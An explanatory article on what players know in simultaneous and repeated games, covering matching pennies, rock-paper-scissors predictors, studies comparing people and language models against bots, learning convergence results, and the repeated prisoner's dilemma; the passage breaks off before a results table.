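# Seeing an Opponent's Past Actions but Not Its Current One: Information in Simultaneous Games

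## What each player knows when it chooses

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In many of the games it studies, called simultaneous games, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example, and a striker facing a goalkeeper or two firms setting next week's prices are in much the same position. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can often see what the other did in earlier rounds, but not what the other is choosing now.

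How useful a record of the opponent's past actions is depends on what it reveals. A player who knows "what the opponent does" might know its current action, its current strategy, or its past actions. The current action is what the opponent does in this round, the current strategy is the rule, which may be random, that produces that action, and the past actions are what it did in earlier rounds. A player can know one of these without knowing the others. For example, a player who knows that the opponent will choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin knows its strategy completely but cannot predict its action better than chance.

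### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, showing Heads or Tails. If the coins match, one player (the matcher) wins 1 from the other; if they differ, the other player (the mismatcher) wins 1. An *action* is what a player does in one round, here Heads or Tails. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so a table needs only the matcher's payoffs:

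| | Mismatcher plays Heads | Mismatcher plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays Heads | 1 | −1 |
| Matcher plays Tails | −1 | 1 |

If the matcher can see the other coin before placing its own, it copies that coin and wins 1 every round. Randomizing does not help the mismatcher, because the matcher sees the result of the toss. If the mismatcher can look instead, it wins 1 every round.

If neither player can see the other's choice before making its own, each can still use a *mixed action*, a probability distribution from which it draws its action for the round. Suppose the matcher plays Heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the matcher's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If q is 1/2, the second factor is zero, so the matcher averages 0 whatever it does. If q is 0.6, the matcher does best by playing Heads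 every time, which gains it an average of 0.2 a round.

Always playing Heads is the matcher's *best response* to that 60–40 mixture, the strategy that earns the most against it. But a matcher who always plays Heads loses to a mismatcher who always plays Tails, who loses to a matcher who always plays Tails, and so on. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, shows that neither player can gain by switching only when both mix half and half. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. The *value* of a zero-sum game is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can prevent the first from exceeding. In this game, the value is 0.

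If the mismatcher truthfully announces that it is about to toss a fair coin, it loses nothing, because the matcher's average payoff stays at 0 for every p. If it tosses the coin and shows the result before the matcher chooses, it loses 1 every round. The strategy is the same in both cases, so the whole loss comes from revealing the draw. Revealing a strategy is harmless only if the strategy is a good one. Announcing the 60–40 mixture, for example, lets the matcher win an average of 0.2 a round.

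A player can also announce its mixture without lowering its guaranteed average in zero-sum games where the best mixture is not half and half. Holzman (2012), in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, works through a game in which the row player receives 8 or 3 in the top row, depending on the column, and 1 or 5 in the bottom row. If the row player must show its action first, its best choice is the top row, and it gets 3. If the column player must show its action first, it picks the second column, and the row player gets 5. With both actions hidden, the row player can do better than 3 by mixing. Choosing a row with a fair coin guarantees it an average of 4, and playing the top row with probability 4/9 guarantees 37/9, about 4.11. The column player can hold the average to 37/9 by choosing the first column with probability 2/9. An opponent who learns the row player's mixture still cannot push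 the average below what that mixture guarantees, as Holzman points out for the fair coin.

John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value of this kind once the players can mix, a result known as the minimax theorem. The textbook *Game Theory, Alive* traces it to a paper of 1928. In symbols, with x and y for the two players' mixtures and A for the payoff table:

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy

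The left side is the first player's average payoff if it must announce its mixture before the opponent replies. The right side is its average payoff if the opponent must announce first. In a zero-sum game the two are equal, so a player who picks its mixture well loses nothing by announcing it first, provided the action drawn from it stays hidden. When the players' interests partly agree, a player may even gain by letting the other see its action.

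### "Simultaneous" describes information

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, take "simultaneously" to mean that no player, when choosing its plan, knows the plan that any other player has chosen. The players don't have to choose at the same time. If the mismatcher puts its coin under a cup on Monday and the matcher places its own on Tuesday without lifting the cup, they have played ordinary matching pennies. Similarly, a sealed bid that arrives a week early still counts as simultaneous, because the other bidders can't see it.

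Game theorists express this with the *information set*, a group of positions that the player about to move cannot tell apart. With the cup down, "Heads underneath" and "Tails underneath" belong to one information set, and the matcher has to pick a single action for both. Lifting the cup splits the set in two, so the matcher can act differently in each. The order of moves, the available actions and the payoffs stay the same, but the matcher's average payoff rises from 0 to 1.

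The players cannot both have this advantage. If each could see the other's coin and react, they would keep turning their coins, the matcher to match and the mismatcher to differ. Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, avoids this problem by noting that most real actions take preparation, which an opponent can sometimes see. His example is the tennis player Andre Agassi, who said that he could read Boris Becker's serve from Becker's tongue. When Becker served from the right-hand side of the court, a tongue in the middle of the lip meant a serve up the middle or at the body, and a tongue in the corner meant a wide one. Agassi presumably learned this pattern from earlier serves, but he was reacting to a sign of the coming serve.

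In Kuhle's version of matching pennies, each player prepares an action, gets a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, and then either goes ahead or starts again. If one player can force play whenever it likes, and its signal is right with probability p, it wins with probability p. With stakes of 1, its average payoff is 2p − 1, which ranges from 0 when the signal reveals nothing to 1 when it always reveals the other player's action.

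If both players must agree to play, each one's chance of winning depends on how accurate its signal is relative to its opponent's. Signals that are right 3/4 and 2/3 of the time give winning chances of 3/5 and 2/5. If both signals are perfect, the players never play, because one of them always sees that it would lose. Kuhle also lets players send decoys. A player who fully controls its opponent's signal should make it true only half the time, because an opponent who knew the signal was always false could infer the truth by assuming the opposite.

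### Counting what observation adds

A *strategy*, which machine-learning papers call a policy, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for everything the player may have observed. "Play Heads first, then copy whatever the opponent did last round" is a strategy, but "Heads" alone is one only if the player has nothing to observe. Holzman formally defines a strategy as assigning a choice to each of the player's information sets, so we can measure what a player can respond to by counting its strategies.

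Take pure strategies, the ones without any randomness. In one round of a two-action game, a player who sees nothing has two of them. A second mover who sees the first move has four:

- always play Heads
- always play Tails
- copy the first mover
- do the opposite of the first mover

In matching pennies, the matcher could win every round by copying the other player's coin, but it cannot use this strategy if it cannot see that coin before choosing.

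Now play the game twice. A player who sees nothing in between has 2 × 2 = 4 plans. If it sees the opponent's first action before the second round, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because it picks a first action, a reply to Heads and a reply to Tails. These counts leave out plans in which the second action depends on the player's own first action. A player who follows its plan already knows what it did, so the omission loses nothing of substance. (Holzman's definition, applied strictly, would include them and give 8 and 32.) Continuing the count in the same way:

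| Rounds | Player sees nothing | Player sees past actions | Player sees past and current actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 16,384 |

A player with more plans to choose from does not necessarily have better ones. Against a mismatcher who tosses a fair coin every round, all 128 of the three-round plans that can use past actions average 0, the same as the 8 that ignore them. But one of the 16,384 plans in the last column wins all three rounds. Seeing past actions helps when the opponent's choices have some pattern, because the player can then use the record to predict the next choice.

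### How well the past is visible

A player's *history* is the record of what it has observed by the time it chooses. If the players in matching pennies show each other their coins after each round, the history in the third round might be that both coins showed Heads in the first round and Tails in the second. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, defines a history more generally as the player's own past actions and any signals it has received, and classifies games by the type of signal.

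Under *perfect monitoring*, every player sees every past action exactly. Under *public monitoring*, players see only a noisy signal of past actions, and they all see the same one. Wolitzky's example is firms that decide how much to produce and then observe the market price. The price depends on everyone's output and on random swings in demand, so a low price could mean that a rival overproduced or that demand was low. Under *private monitoring*, each player receives its own signal. Here the example is firms that set prices and then see only their own sales. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) mentions secret price-cutting, trade in goods of uncertain quality and observation errors as applications.

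Whether the players share the signal matters as much as how noisy it is. Firms that all see the same price can agree in advance how to respond to a low one, and each will know when that response is due. Each firm still knows its own past output, which the others never saw. As Wolitzky notes, this private knowledge does not matter if every firm's strategy depends only on the public signal. A firm that sees only its own poor sales is worse off, because it does not know whether a rival cut its price or what the rival has seen.

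Perfect monitoring differs from *perfect information*, which means that a player knows every earlier move when its turn comes. Chess has perfect information, but repeated matching pennies does not, even with perfect monitoring, because in each round the players choose without knowing each other's current choice.

A perfect record of past actions can also fail to reveal the opponent's strategy. Osborne observes that the half-and-half equilibrium can also describe a population in which nobody tosses a coin. Half the people who might take a given role always play Heads, the other half always play Tails, and the opponent is drawn at random. In a single meeting with a stranger, the odds are the same as against a coin-tosser. If the same person returns for a second round, remembering their first action is enough to predict the next one if they always play the same way, but doesn't help if they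 toss a coin. Even a longer record can be ambiguous. If the other player has never played Tails, a hundred Heads in a row fits both an opponent who always plays Heads and one who will switch to Tails for good the first time the other player does.

### Hidden actions and hidden states

An opponent's cards are hidden in a different way from its current action. Holzman uses bridge to distinguish complete information from perfect information. Experienced players have complete information because they know the rules and the odds, but imperfect information because they cannot see one another's hands. A hand is a hidden state. Chance fixes it before play begins, it affects the value of every later action, and a player may reveal it by acting on it.

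*Game Theory, Alive* has an example of how harmful that can be. A fair coin decides which of two zero-sum games the players are in. After Heads, the first player gets 8 or 2 from the top row, depending on the second player's column, and 6 or 0 from the bottom row. After Tails, it gets 2 or 6 from the top row and 4 or 10 from the bottom. If neither player knows how the coin landed, the value is 5. Suppose instead that only the first player knows, and that it must show its move before the second player chooses. If it plays the better row each time, top after Heads and bottom after Tails, its move reveals the coin. The second player then picks the column that is worst for the first player, who averages (2 + 4)/2 = 3. The first player would do better to ignore the coin and always play the bottom row, which averages 5 against either column. *Game Theory, Alive* compares this to the Allies' position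 after they broke the German Enigma code in the Second World War, when acting on a decoded message risked showing the Germans that the code was no longer safe.

The second player in that example sees the current action and has to infer the state. In matching pennies there is no state to infer, and each player lacks only the opponent's current action. If the opponent chooses by tossing a coin each round, no number of earlier rounds helps the player predict that action.

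## Rock-paper-scissors: predicting an action that cannot be seen

*High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot hand, built at the University of Tokyo, that beats people at rock-paper-scissors every time. A high-speed camera checks the person's hand every 2 milliseconds. Software turns each image into black and white, finds the fingertip, and scans a line a few pixels behind it. The number of changes between black and white along that line depends on how many fingers are out, so the software can tell rock, paper and scissors apart. The robot then forms the winning shape within 30 milliseconds. A person takes about 60 milliseconds to change shape, and the robot starts moving about 30 milliseconds after the person does, so the two hands finish at almost the same time and people don't notice the delay.

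Like a matcher who can see the other coin, the robot responds to the current action instead of predicting it, so choosing at random would not help the person. A player without such a camera has only the record of earlier rounds to predict from.

### A predictor that counts pairs

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A simple way to use the record is to count what the opponent did after each pair of consecutive actions. Any of three actions could follow each of the nine possible pairs, so the predictor keeps 27 counts.

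Say that the opponent's first twelve actions were Rock, Paper, Scissors, Rock, Paper, Rock, Rock, Paper, Scissors, Scissors, Rock, Paper. The predictor chooses its thirteenth action as follows:

1. It looks up the opponent's latest pair, which is Rock then Paper.
2. It finds that this pair has come up three times before. Scissors followed it twice (in rounds 3 and 9) and Rock once (in round 6).
3. It forecasts Scissors with probability 2/3 and Rock with probability 1/3.
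4. It plays Rock, which beats Scissors and ties with Rock. If the forecast is right, this earns 2/3 on average.
5. It sees what the opponent actually played and adds 1 to the matching count.

The best choice in this example is the one that beats the most likely action, but this isn't always the case. If the forecast is 40% Rock, 35% Scissors and 25% Paper, then Paper, which beats Rock, earns an average of 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. Rock earns more, 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, because it loses only to Paper, the least likely action.

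The predictor also has to choose how far back to look. In a game of 300 rounds, each pair occurs about 33 times on average, each run of three actions about 11 times, and each run of four fewer than 4 times. A longer memory can pick up more complicated patterns, but it takes more rounds to learn them, and the opponent may have changed its behavior by then.

### Beating the predictor

The pair-counting predictor is deterministic except when counts tie. An opponent who knows the rule can therefore keep the same 27 counts of its own past actions and work out the predictor's next action. In the example, the opponent knows that the predictor will play Rock, so it plays Paper and wins. Knowing a deterministic strategy and the history it uses gives the opponent the same information as seeing the current action.

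The predictor learns from the loss, but slowly. After Rock then Paper, the counts are two for Scissors, one for Rock and one for Paper. The next time the pair comes up, the predictor plays Rock again and loses to Paper again, which ties Scissors and Paper at two. If the predictor breaks the tie at random, it plays Rock half the time (to beat Scissors) and Scissors half the time (to beat Paper). The opponent can then play Rock, which wins half the time and never loses. The opponent could also play a false pattern and exploit the predictor's response to it later.

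Suppose the predictor expects to be outguessed in this way. It planned to play Rock but expects the opponent to play Paper, so it switches to Scissors. An opponent who foresees the switch plays Rock, and a predictor who foresees that plays Paper. One more round of the same reasoning brings the predictor back to Rock. Each player can justify any of its three actions by assuming that the other stops reasoning at a particular point, and the rules of the game don't determine that point.

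A player can avoid the problem by choosing each action with probability 1/3. Whatever the opponent does, the player wins, ties and loses equally often, and averages 0. This is the game's only equilibrium strategy, and like the fair coin in matching pennies, it is safe even if the opponent knows it. But it also averages 0 against an opponent who plays Rock every time, even though always playing Paper would earn 1 a round.

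A player must take some risk to exploit an opponent. If it plays Paper half the time and Rock and Scissors a quarter of the time each, it gains an average of 0.25 a round against constant Rock but loses an average of 0.25 a round against constant Scissors. It can raise the potential gain only by raising the potential loss. Some learning rules limit the total loss over a long game, but no strategy can guarantee a profit against every opponent, because the opponent may be choosing uniformly at random.

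### What people do

People do not mix uniformly, although their overall totals can make it look as if they do. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, recruited 360 students at Zhejiang University and had them play 300 rounds in 60 groups of six. A computer re-paired the players at random every round, so nobody could build up a record of one particular opponent. After each round, it showed each player both actions and the player's own payoff. A tie was worth 1 point, a loss 0 and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. The students received cash in proportion to their points.

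The researchers dropped one group whose players rarely changed their action. The other 354 students played Rock 36% of the time, Paper 33% and Scissors 32%, which is close to equilibrium. But their consecutive choices were not independent. Players who won were much more likely to repeat their action than to switch to either alternative. Except in the groups where a win paid only 1.1, players who lost tended to switch to the action that would have won. For example, after losing with Rock to Paper, they most often played Scissors.

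These habits produced slow cycles in the groups as a whole. A group would drift from slightly too much Rock to slightly too much Paper, then to too much Scissors, and back to Rock. On average, a full cycle took between about 32 and 56 rounds, depending on the payoff for winning. If the players had all been mixing independently, there would have been no consistent direction. Wang, Xu and Zhou could reproduce the cycles with a model in which each player's chance of repeating or switching depends only on whether it won, tied or lost the previous round:

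| Points for a win | Observed cycles per round | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

The model takes its probabilities from the students' own choices, so it shows that these habits are enough to produce the cycles but does not explain where the habits come from. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019) points out that they could be a by-product of some simpler learning process.

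An opponent who met the same person every round could exploit these habits. If the opponent has just beaten the person's Rock with Paper, they should expect Scissors next and play Rock. Counting how often the person had played each action would not reveal this pattern, because each action's share is close to a third.

Wang, Xu and Zhou also calculated that some such habits, if everyone in a group shared them, could earn about 10% more than uniform mixing when the payoff for winning is large. These habits work by making ties rarer, which helps when a win is worth more than 2 points because a decisive round then gives the two players more points in total than a tie does. When a win is worth exactly 2 points, every round gives the pair 2 points and the advantage disappears, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that uniform mixing is unbeatable in the zero-sum game.

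In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had people play against bots to find out which patterns people can exploit. In one experiment, each bot followed a fixed pattern. In the other, each bot looked for a particular pattern in the person's play and exploited it. People learned to exploit simple transitions from one action to the next in a bot's play, and they changed their own transitions when a bot was exploiting them. They did little of either when the patterns were more complicated.

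### People and language models against the same bots

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used the data from these experiments, which cover 411 people and 129,087 choices. They also had four language models play the same bots. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 bots, making 90,000 choices. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Before every choice, the model received the rules and a full list of both players' earlier actions.

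Seven of the bots followed fixed rules 90% of the time. From simplest to most complicated, the rules were:

- Bots 1 and 2 responded to their own last action. For example, Bot 1 played whatever would beat it, so it cycled through Rock, Paper and Scissors.
- Bots 3 and 4 responded to the opponent's last action. Bot 4 copied it.
- Bots 5 and 6 repeated or changed their last action depending on whether they had won, tied or lost.
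- Bot 7 also took into account how it had changed its action the time before.

A player who knew the rule could win about 90% of rounds, compared with a third for someone choosing at random. The other eight bots kept counts of the opponent's past behavior and always played to beat the action they predicted. Bot 14 was the pair-counting predictor described above.

Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the fixed bots, mostly because they reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner. People's win rate eventually reached a similar level. GPT OSS 120B, by contrast, won less often as the game continued. The researchers suspect that it could not make good use of the growing record of past actions, although it had access to all of them.

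The players' results differed more against the more complicated bots. No player did much better than chance against Bot 7. People and GPT OSS 120B were also near chance against Bots 5 and 6, where the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 did better. The bots that made predictions were harder for everyone. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B had win rates below one third, so they would have done better by choosing at random. The other three models stayed slightly above one third.

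These results are much better than those of earlier language models. In a similar ten-round test published in 2024, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 could do some basic prediction but was worse than people.

#### Programs that imitate the players

Win rates do not show how a player chooses, so Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues studied this with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer programs to improve their score. Each program was a short piece of Python that read a game round by round and gave probabilities for the player's next action. AlphaEvolve scored the programs on how well they predicted the player and how simple they were. The researchers developed the programs on half of the games and tested them on the other half. For each player, they then picked the simplest program whose accuracy was close to the best.

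All the programs predicted their players much better than assuming that each move was equally likely. They also beat a standard type of model from behavioral game theory, which the researchers had extended to use the last two rounds. A neural network predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the programs did, but was worse at predicting the other three.

Each program had two main parts. The first was a table of how well the player's own actions had worked. In most programs, this table held a value for each action after each combination of the two players' last actions, for a total of 27 values. The second was a model of the opponent's actions, which the program used to predict the opponent's next action and favor the action that would beat it.

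| Player | Values for own actions | Model of the opponent | Learns about actions it did not play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | How often it plays each action (3 entries) | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | How often it plays each action (3 entries) | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 27 | What it plays after each action (9 entries) | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | What it plays after each pair of actions (27 entries) | Yes |

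GPT 5.1's model of the opponent is the same kind of table as the pair-counting predictor's. The program for people has a much cruder model, which on its own would be useless against Bot 1, because Bot 1 plays each action a third of the time but in a fixed order. The program can still learn to beat Bot 1 through its other table, by learning which action tends to win after a given combination. That fits with Brockbank and Vul's finding that people can exploit simple transitions.

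Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the stronger models' higher win rates to their more detailed models of the opponent. Another possible reason appears in the last column of the table. After a round, a player can work out what each of its three actions would have earned against the opponent's action, which it has just seen. The programs for the language models use this information, while the program for people updates only the action played. Learning about three actions at a time should help a player find a good reply sooner, particularly against Bots 5 and 6, whose next action depends on both players' last actions. The two explanations are hard to separate here because the three most successful players have both advantages. The programs are also only hypotheses about how the players choose, as the researchers emphasize, since a program can predict someone's choices well without working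 in the same way.

None of the programs accounts for an opponent that is also modeling the player. This may be why even the best models barely broke even against the hardest bots. To beat Bot 14 consistently, a player has to use its own past actions to work out what Bot 14 will predict, and play accordingly.

### Changing the payoffs and the names

Language models' training data contains a lot of writing about rock-paper-scissors, so they might play it well by recalling advice instead of working out what to do. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering the game. The study used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model played 24-round games against another copy of itself and against four simple programs. One program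 chose uniformly at random, one repeated a cycle, one countered the model's most frequent action and one countered its latest action.

In the ordinary game, the Claude models did best against the cycle, followed by Llama. All the models scored close to zero against the uniform mixer, because every strategy averages zero against it. They also scored close to zero against the program that countered their most frequent action.

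The researchers then reversed which action beats which, so that Scissors beats Rock and Rock beats Paper. The game is the same apart from the names. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 played about as well as before, but Mistral Large, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek R1, took longer to adapt and became less consistent.

In another version, the names stayed the same but a win by Paper over Rock counted for three points instead of one, with a matching loss for the other player. Most models had more trouble with this change, and many kept playing close to uniformly. Uniform play is no longer safe, because an opponent who always plays Paper gains 3 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, for an average gain of 2/3 of a point a round. The models had even more trouble when both the names and the payoffs changed.

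Georgousis and colleagues treat a shift toward actions with higher payoffs as a sign that a model has understood the new game. That shift is the right response to an opponent who keeps choosing uniformly at random, but it is not the equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, is to choose Scissors with probability 3/5 and Rock and Paper with probability 1/5 each. Against Rock, for example, it loses 1 point with probability 3/5 and wins 3 points with probability 1/5, for an average of 0. Scissors gets the extra weight, even though it is not part of the high-stakes result, because it beats the Paper that players are now tempted to choose. A model that moved toward Paper could therefore be exploiting its opponent or misunderstanding the game, depending on whom it was facing. Scores between two copies of the same model don't help much, since they average zero by symmetry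 however badly the copies play.

### When both players learn

The bots in these experiments followed fixed rules, even when those rules made them adapt. Two people, or two language models, may both revise their strategies as they play. Each is then trying to predict an opponent whose behavior depends on its own.

Game theorists often represent such a learner as a player with a list of strategies the opponent might use and a probability for each. After every round, the player updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of strategies that made the observed action likely. Suppose a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to be choosing uniformly at random or to be a bot that plays the next action in a fixed cycle 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. An action that fits the cycle has probability 0.9 under the cycling strategy and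 1/3 under the uniform one, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the cycle by 2.7. After five such actions, the odds are about 143 to 1. If the next action breaks the cycle, it multiplies the odds by 0.15, lowering them to about 22 to 1.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this kind of learning can succeed even when both players are learning. Their main condition is that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which roughly means that the player doesn't give zero probability to anything that could actually happen in the game. Giving the opponent's true strategy a positive probability is enough. If each player also plays a best response to its beliefs, its forecasts of the rest of the game eventually become accurate, and the players end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

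In rock-paper-scissors, an accurate forecast of the opponent's probabilities may still be of little use. If both players settle on playing each action with equal probability, each will guess the other's action correctly only a third of the time.

The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose the player with two strategies on its list, the cycle and uniform mixing, faces an opponent that follows the cycle for 100 rounds and then starts playing to beat anyone who expects the cycle. The player becomes almost certain of the cycle, starts losing, and moves back toward believing that the opponent is mixing uniformly. The opponent's actual strategy isn't on the list, so Bayes' rule can only shift the player's belief between two wrong strategies.

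John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the problem goes deeper than the length of the list. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) summarizes it as a conflict between requiring players' beliefs to contain a grain of truth and requiring players to play a best response after every possible history. The strategies that players can learn to predict often do not include the best responses.

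The predictors from earlier give a rough idea of why. Suppose each player's list contains every predictor that looks back up to four actions. The best response to that list has to track all those predictors, weigh them against each other and beat the likely ones, so it is more complicated than anything on the list. If both players respond this way, each is using a strategy that is missing from the other's list. Adding that strategy to both lists makes the best response more complicated again.

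Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle in 2001, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. They changed each player's payoffs in matching pennies by small random amounts at the start, and each player knew only its own payoffs. They proved that perfectly rational players in this game can fail to learn to predict each other, whatever learning rules they use. A perfectly rational player randomizes only when its options are exactly equal in value, and the random changes make this very unlikely, so it nearly always has a single best action. But if its opponent could predict that action, the opponent would exploit it, and the player would then want to do something else. Acting on a prediction gives the other player new information, which can make the prediction wrong.

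#### A convergence result for language-model agents

Kang proves that learning can still work in many games for players who are more like language models than perfectly rational agents. Some earlier research suggests that language models learn from a record roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, at least when what they are learning about stays the same. Other research finds that they do not reliably choose the best action given their beliefs. Kang therefore assumes that an agent picks one strategy from its list at random, according to its current probabilities, and plays a best response to it.

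At first, this can differ substantially from playing a best response to the whole belief. An agent that gives two strategies probabilities of 60% and 40% will act on the less likely one in 40% of rounds. The difference shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. At odds of 143 to 1, it acts on the wrong strategy less than 1% of the time.

For the main theorem, the agents play the same game indefinitely, value later payoffs less than earlier ones, see every past action exactly and know the payoffs. Kang also makes three further assumptions:

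- Each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.
- Each agent chooses from a finite list of possible strategies for the others, and the record eventually tells the true one apart from the rest. This makes the agent's belief settle on a single strategy.
- The game is not of a type called MM*, in which no player can do as well by committing to one action as it can by mixing.

Under these assumptions, the agents' behavior almost certainly comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The agents don't need any special training. Following work by Thomas Norman in 2022, Kang gets around part of Nachbar's problem by not requiring the agents to predict what would happen after histories that never occur. A further result covers agents who start without knowing the payoffs and see only their own, with some noise.

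The last assumption rules out rock-paper-scissors. A game is MM* if, in a single round, the most each player can guarantee itself by committing to one action is less than what it can get by best responding to the opponent's most damaging mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, every action has a reply that beats it, so committing to one guarantees only −1. The opponent's most damaging mixture is uniform, and against it the player gets 0. This is true for both players, so the game is MM*, and so is matching pennies. Norman showed that learning and best responses can remain incompatible in these games even if players only have to predict what actually happens.

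In the remaining games, the theorem depends heavily on the assumption about the list. That assumption can hold if the other agents use one of a few recognizable strategies. It is harder to justify if they are language models that keep changing their behavior in response to the record, because each agent's list then has to include how the others learn. Kang also tests the theory in simulations of five games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is not MM*. A player who commits to defecting there gets the payoff for mutual defection, which is also the lowest payoff an opponent can hold it to. But the game can have many equilibria, some with steady cooperation and some with none, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach.

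## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: how delay and noise affect cooperation

In rock-paper-scissors, a record of past actions can help a player predict the opponent's next action. Such a prediction doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the same action is best whatever the opponent does. The record is still useful there because it lets each player make its future actions depend on what the other does now.

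The two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it is better in both cases. But two players who each follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Economists call the four payoffs the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same problem.

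Seeing the other player's current action would not produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A player who moved second and saw the first move would defect either way, and the first player, expecting this, would defect too.

### Strategies that depend on the past

Playing many rounds doesn't help either if the players never find out what the other did. Their later actions then cannot depend on earlier ones, so a player loses nothing by defecting. If they can see past actions, they can use conditional strategies. Two of the best known are:

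- *Tit-for-tat*: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous action.
- *Grim trigger*: cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round.

If the other player defects only in round 3, a player using tit-for-tat defects only in round 4, while a player using grim trigger defects from round 4 onward.

The threat of grim trigger prevents defection only if the players care enough about later rounds. Let a point in the next round be worth δ points now, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, for example, δ is 0.9.

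A player who always cooperates with a grim-trigger opponent gets 3 points every round, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 points once. The opponent then defects forever, and the best reply is to do the same, for 1 point a round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. With general payoffs, the condition is

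δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what the player gains in the round it defects. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the player loses in each later round. Defecting later doesn't change the answer, because the player faces the same comparison in every round.

Tit-for-tat is a weaker threat. A player can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds it gets 5 + 0δ instead of 3 + 3δ, so it gains by defecting whenever δ is below 2/3.

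Meeting these conditions makes cooperation an equilibrium, but always defecting is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so they have no reason to cooperate in any round.

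### Why a shorter delay helps

Until a round ends, neither player can respond to what the other is doing in it. Suppose that payoffs build up at a steady rate and that the players see each other's actions after a delay of Δ seconds. If they discount the future at rate r per second, then

δ = exp(−rΔ)

A shorter delay brings δ closer to 1. If the game ends at a random time, after 60 seconds on average, r is 1/60 per second. Then δ is 0.37 with a delay of 60 seconds, 0.85 with a delay of 10 seconds and 0.98 with a delay of one second. With the payoffs above, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if exp(−rΔ) ≥ 0.5, which holds for delays up to about 42 seconds.

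The players still choose without seeing each other's current action. A shorter delay only reduces how much a defector can gain before the other player finds out.

Cooperation between players can be bad for everyone else. In the early 1990s, US airlines began using a computerized system called ATPCO to change prices and monitor rivals' prices quickly. According to the US Department of Justice, this made it easier for the airlines to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

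### Changing how often players can respond

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, cite the airline case as a reason to test the effect of speed in the laboratory. They paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for 60-second periods, with a new random partner each time. The length of a period and the possible earnings were the same in all three versions of the experiment:

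- In continuous play, the students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time and see their partner's switches almost immediately.
- With eight subperiods, they saw their partner's choice only at the end of each subperiod, when the computer also set their payoffs.
- With a single choice, they saw nothing until the 60 seconds were over.

Mutual cooperation for a full period paid 10 points, and the sucker's payoff was 0. The researchers combined two values of the temptation with two values of the punishment to make four versions of the payoffs. After 12 periods of practice, the median pair spent the following share of its time in mutual cooperation:

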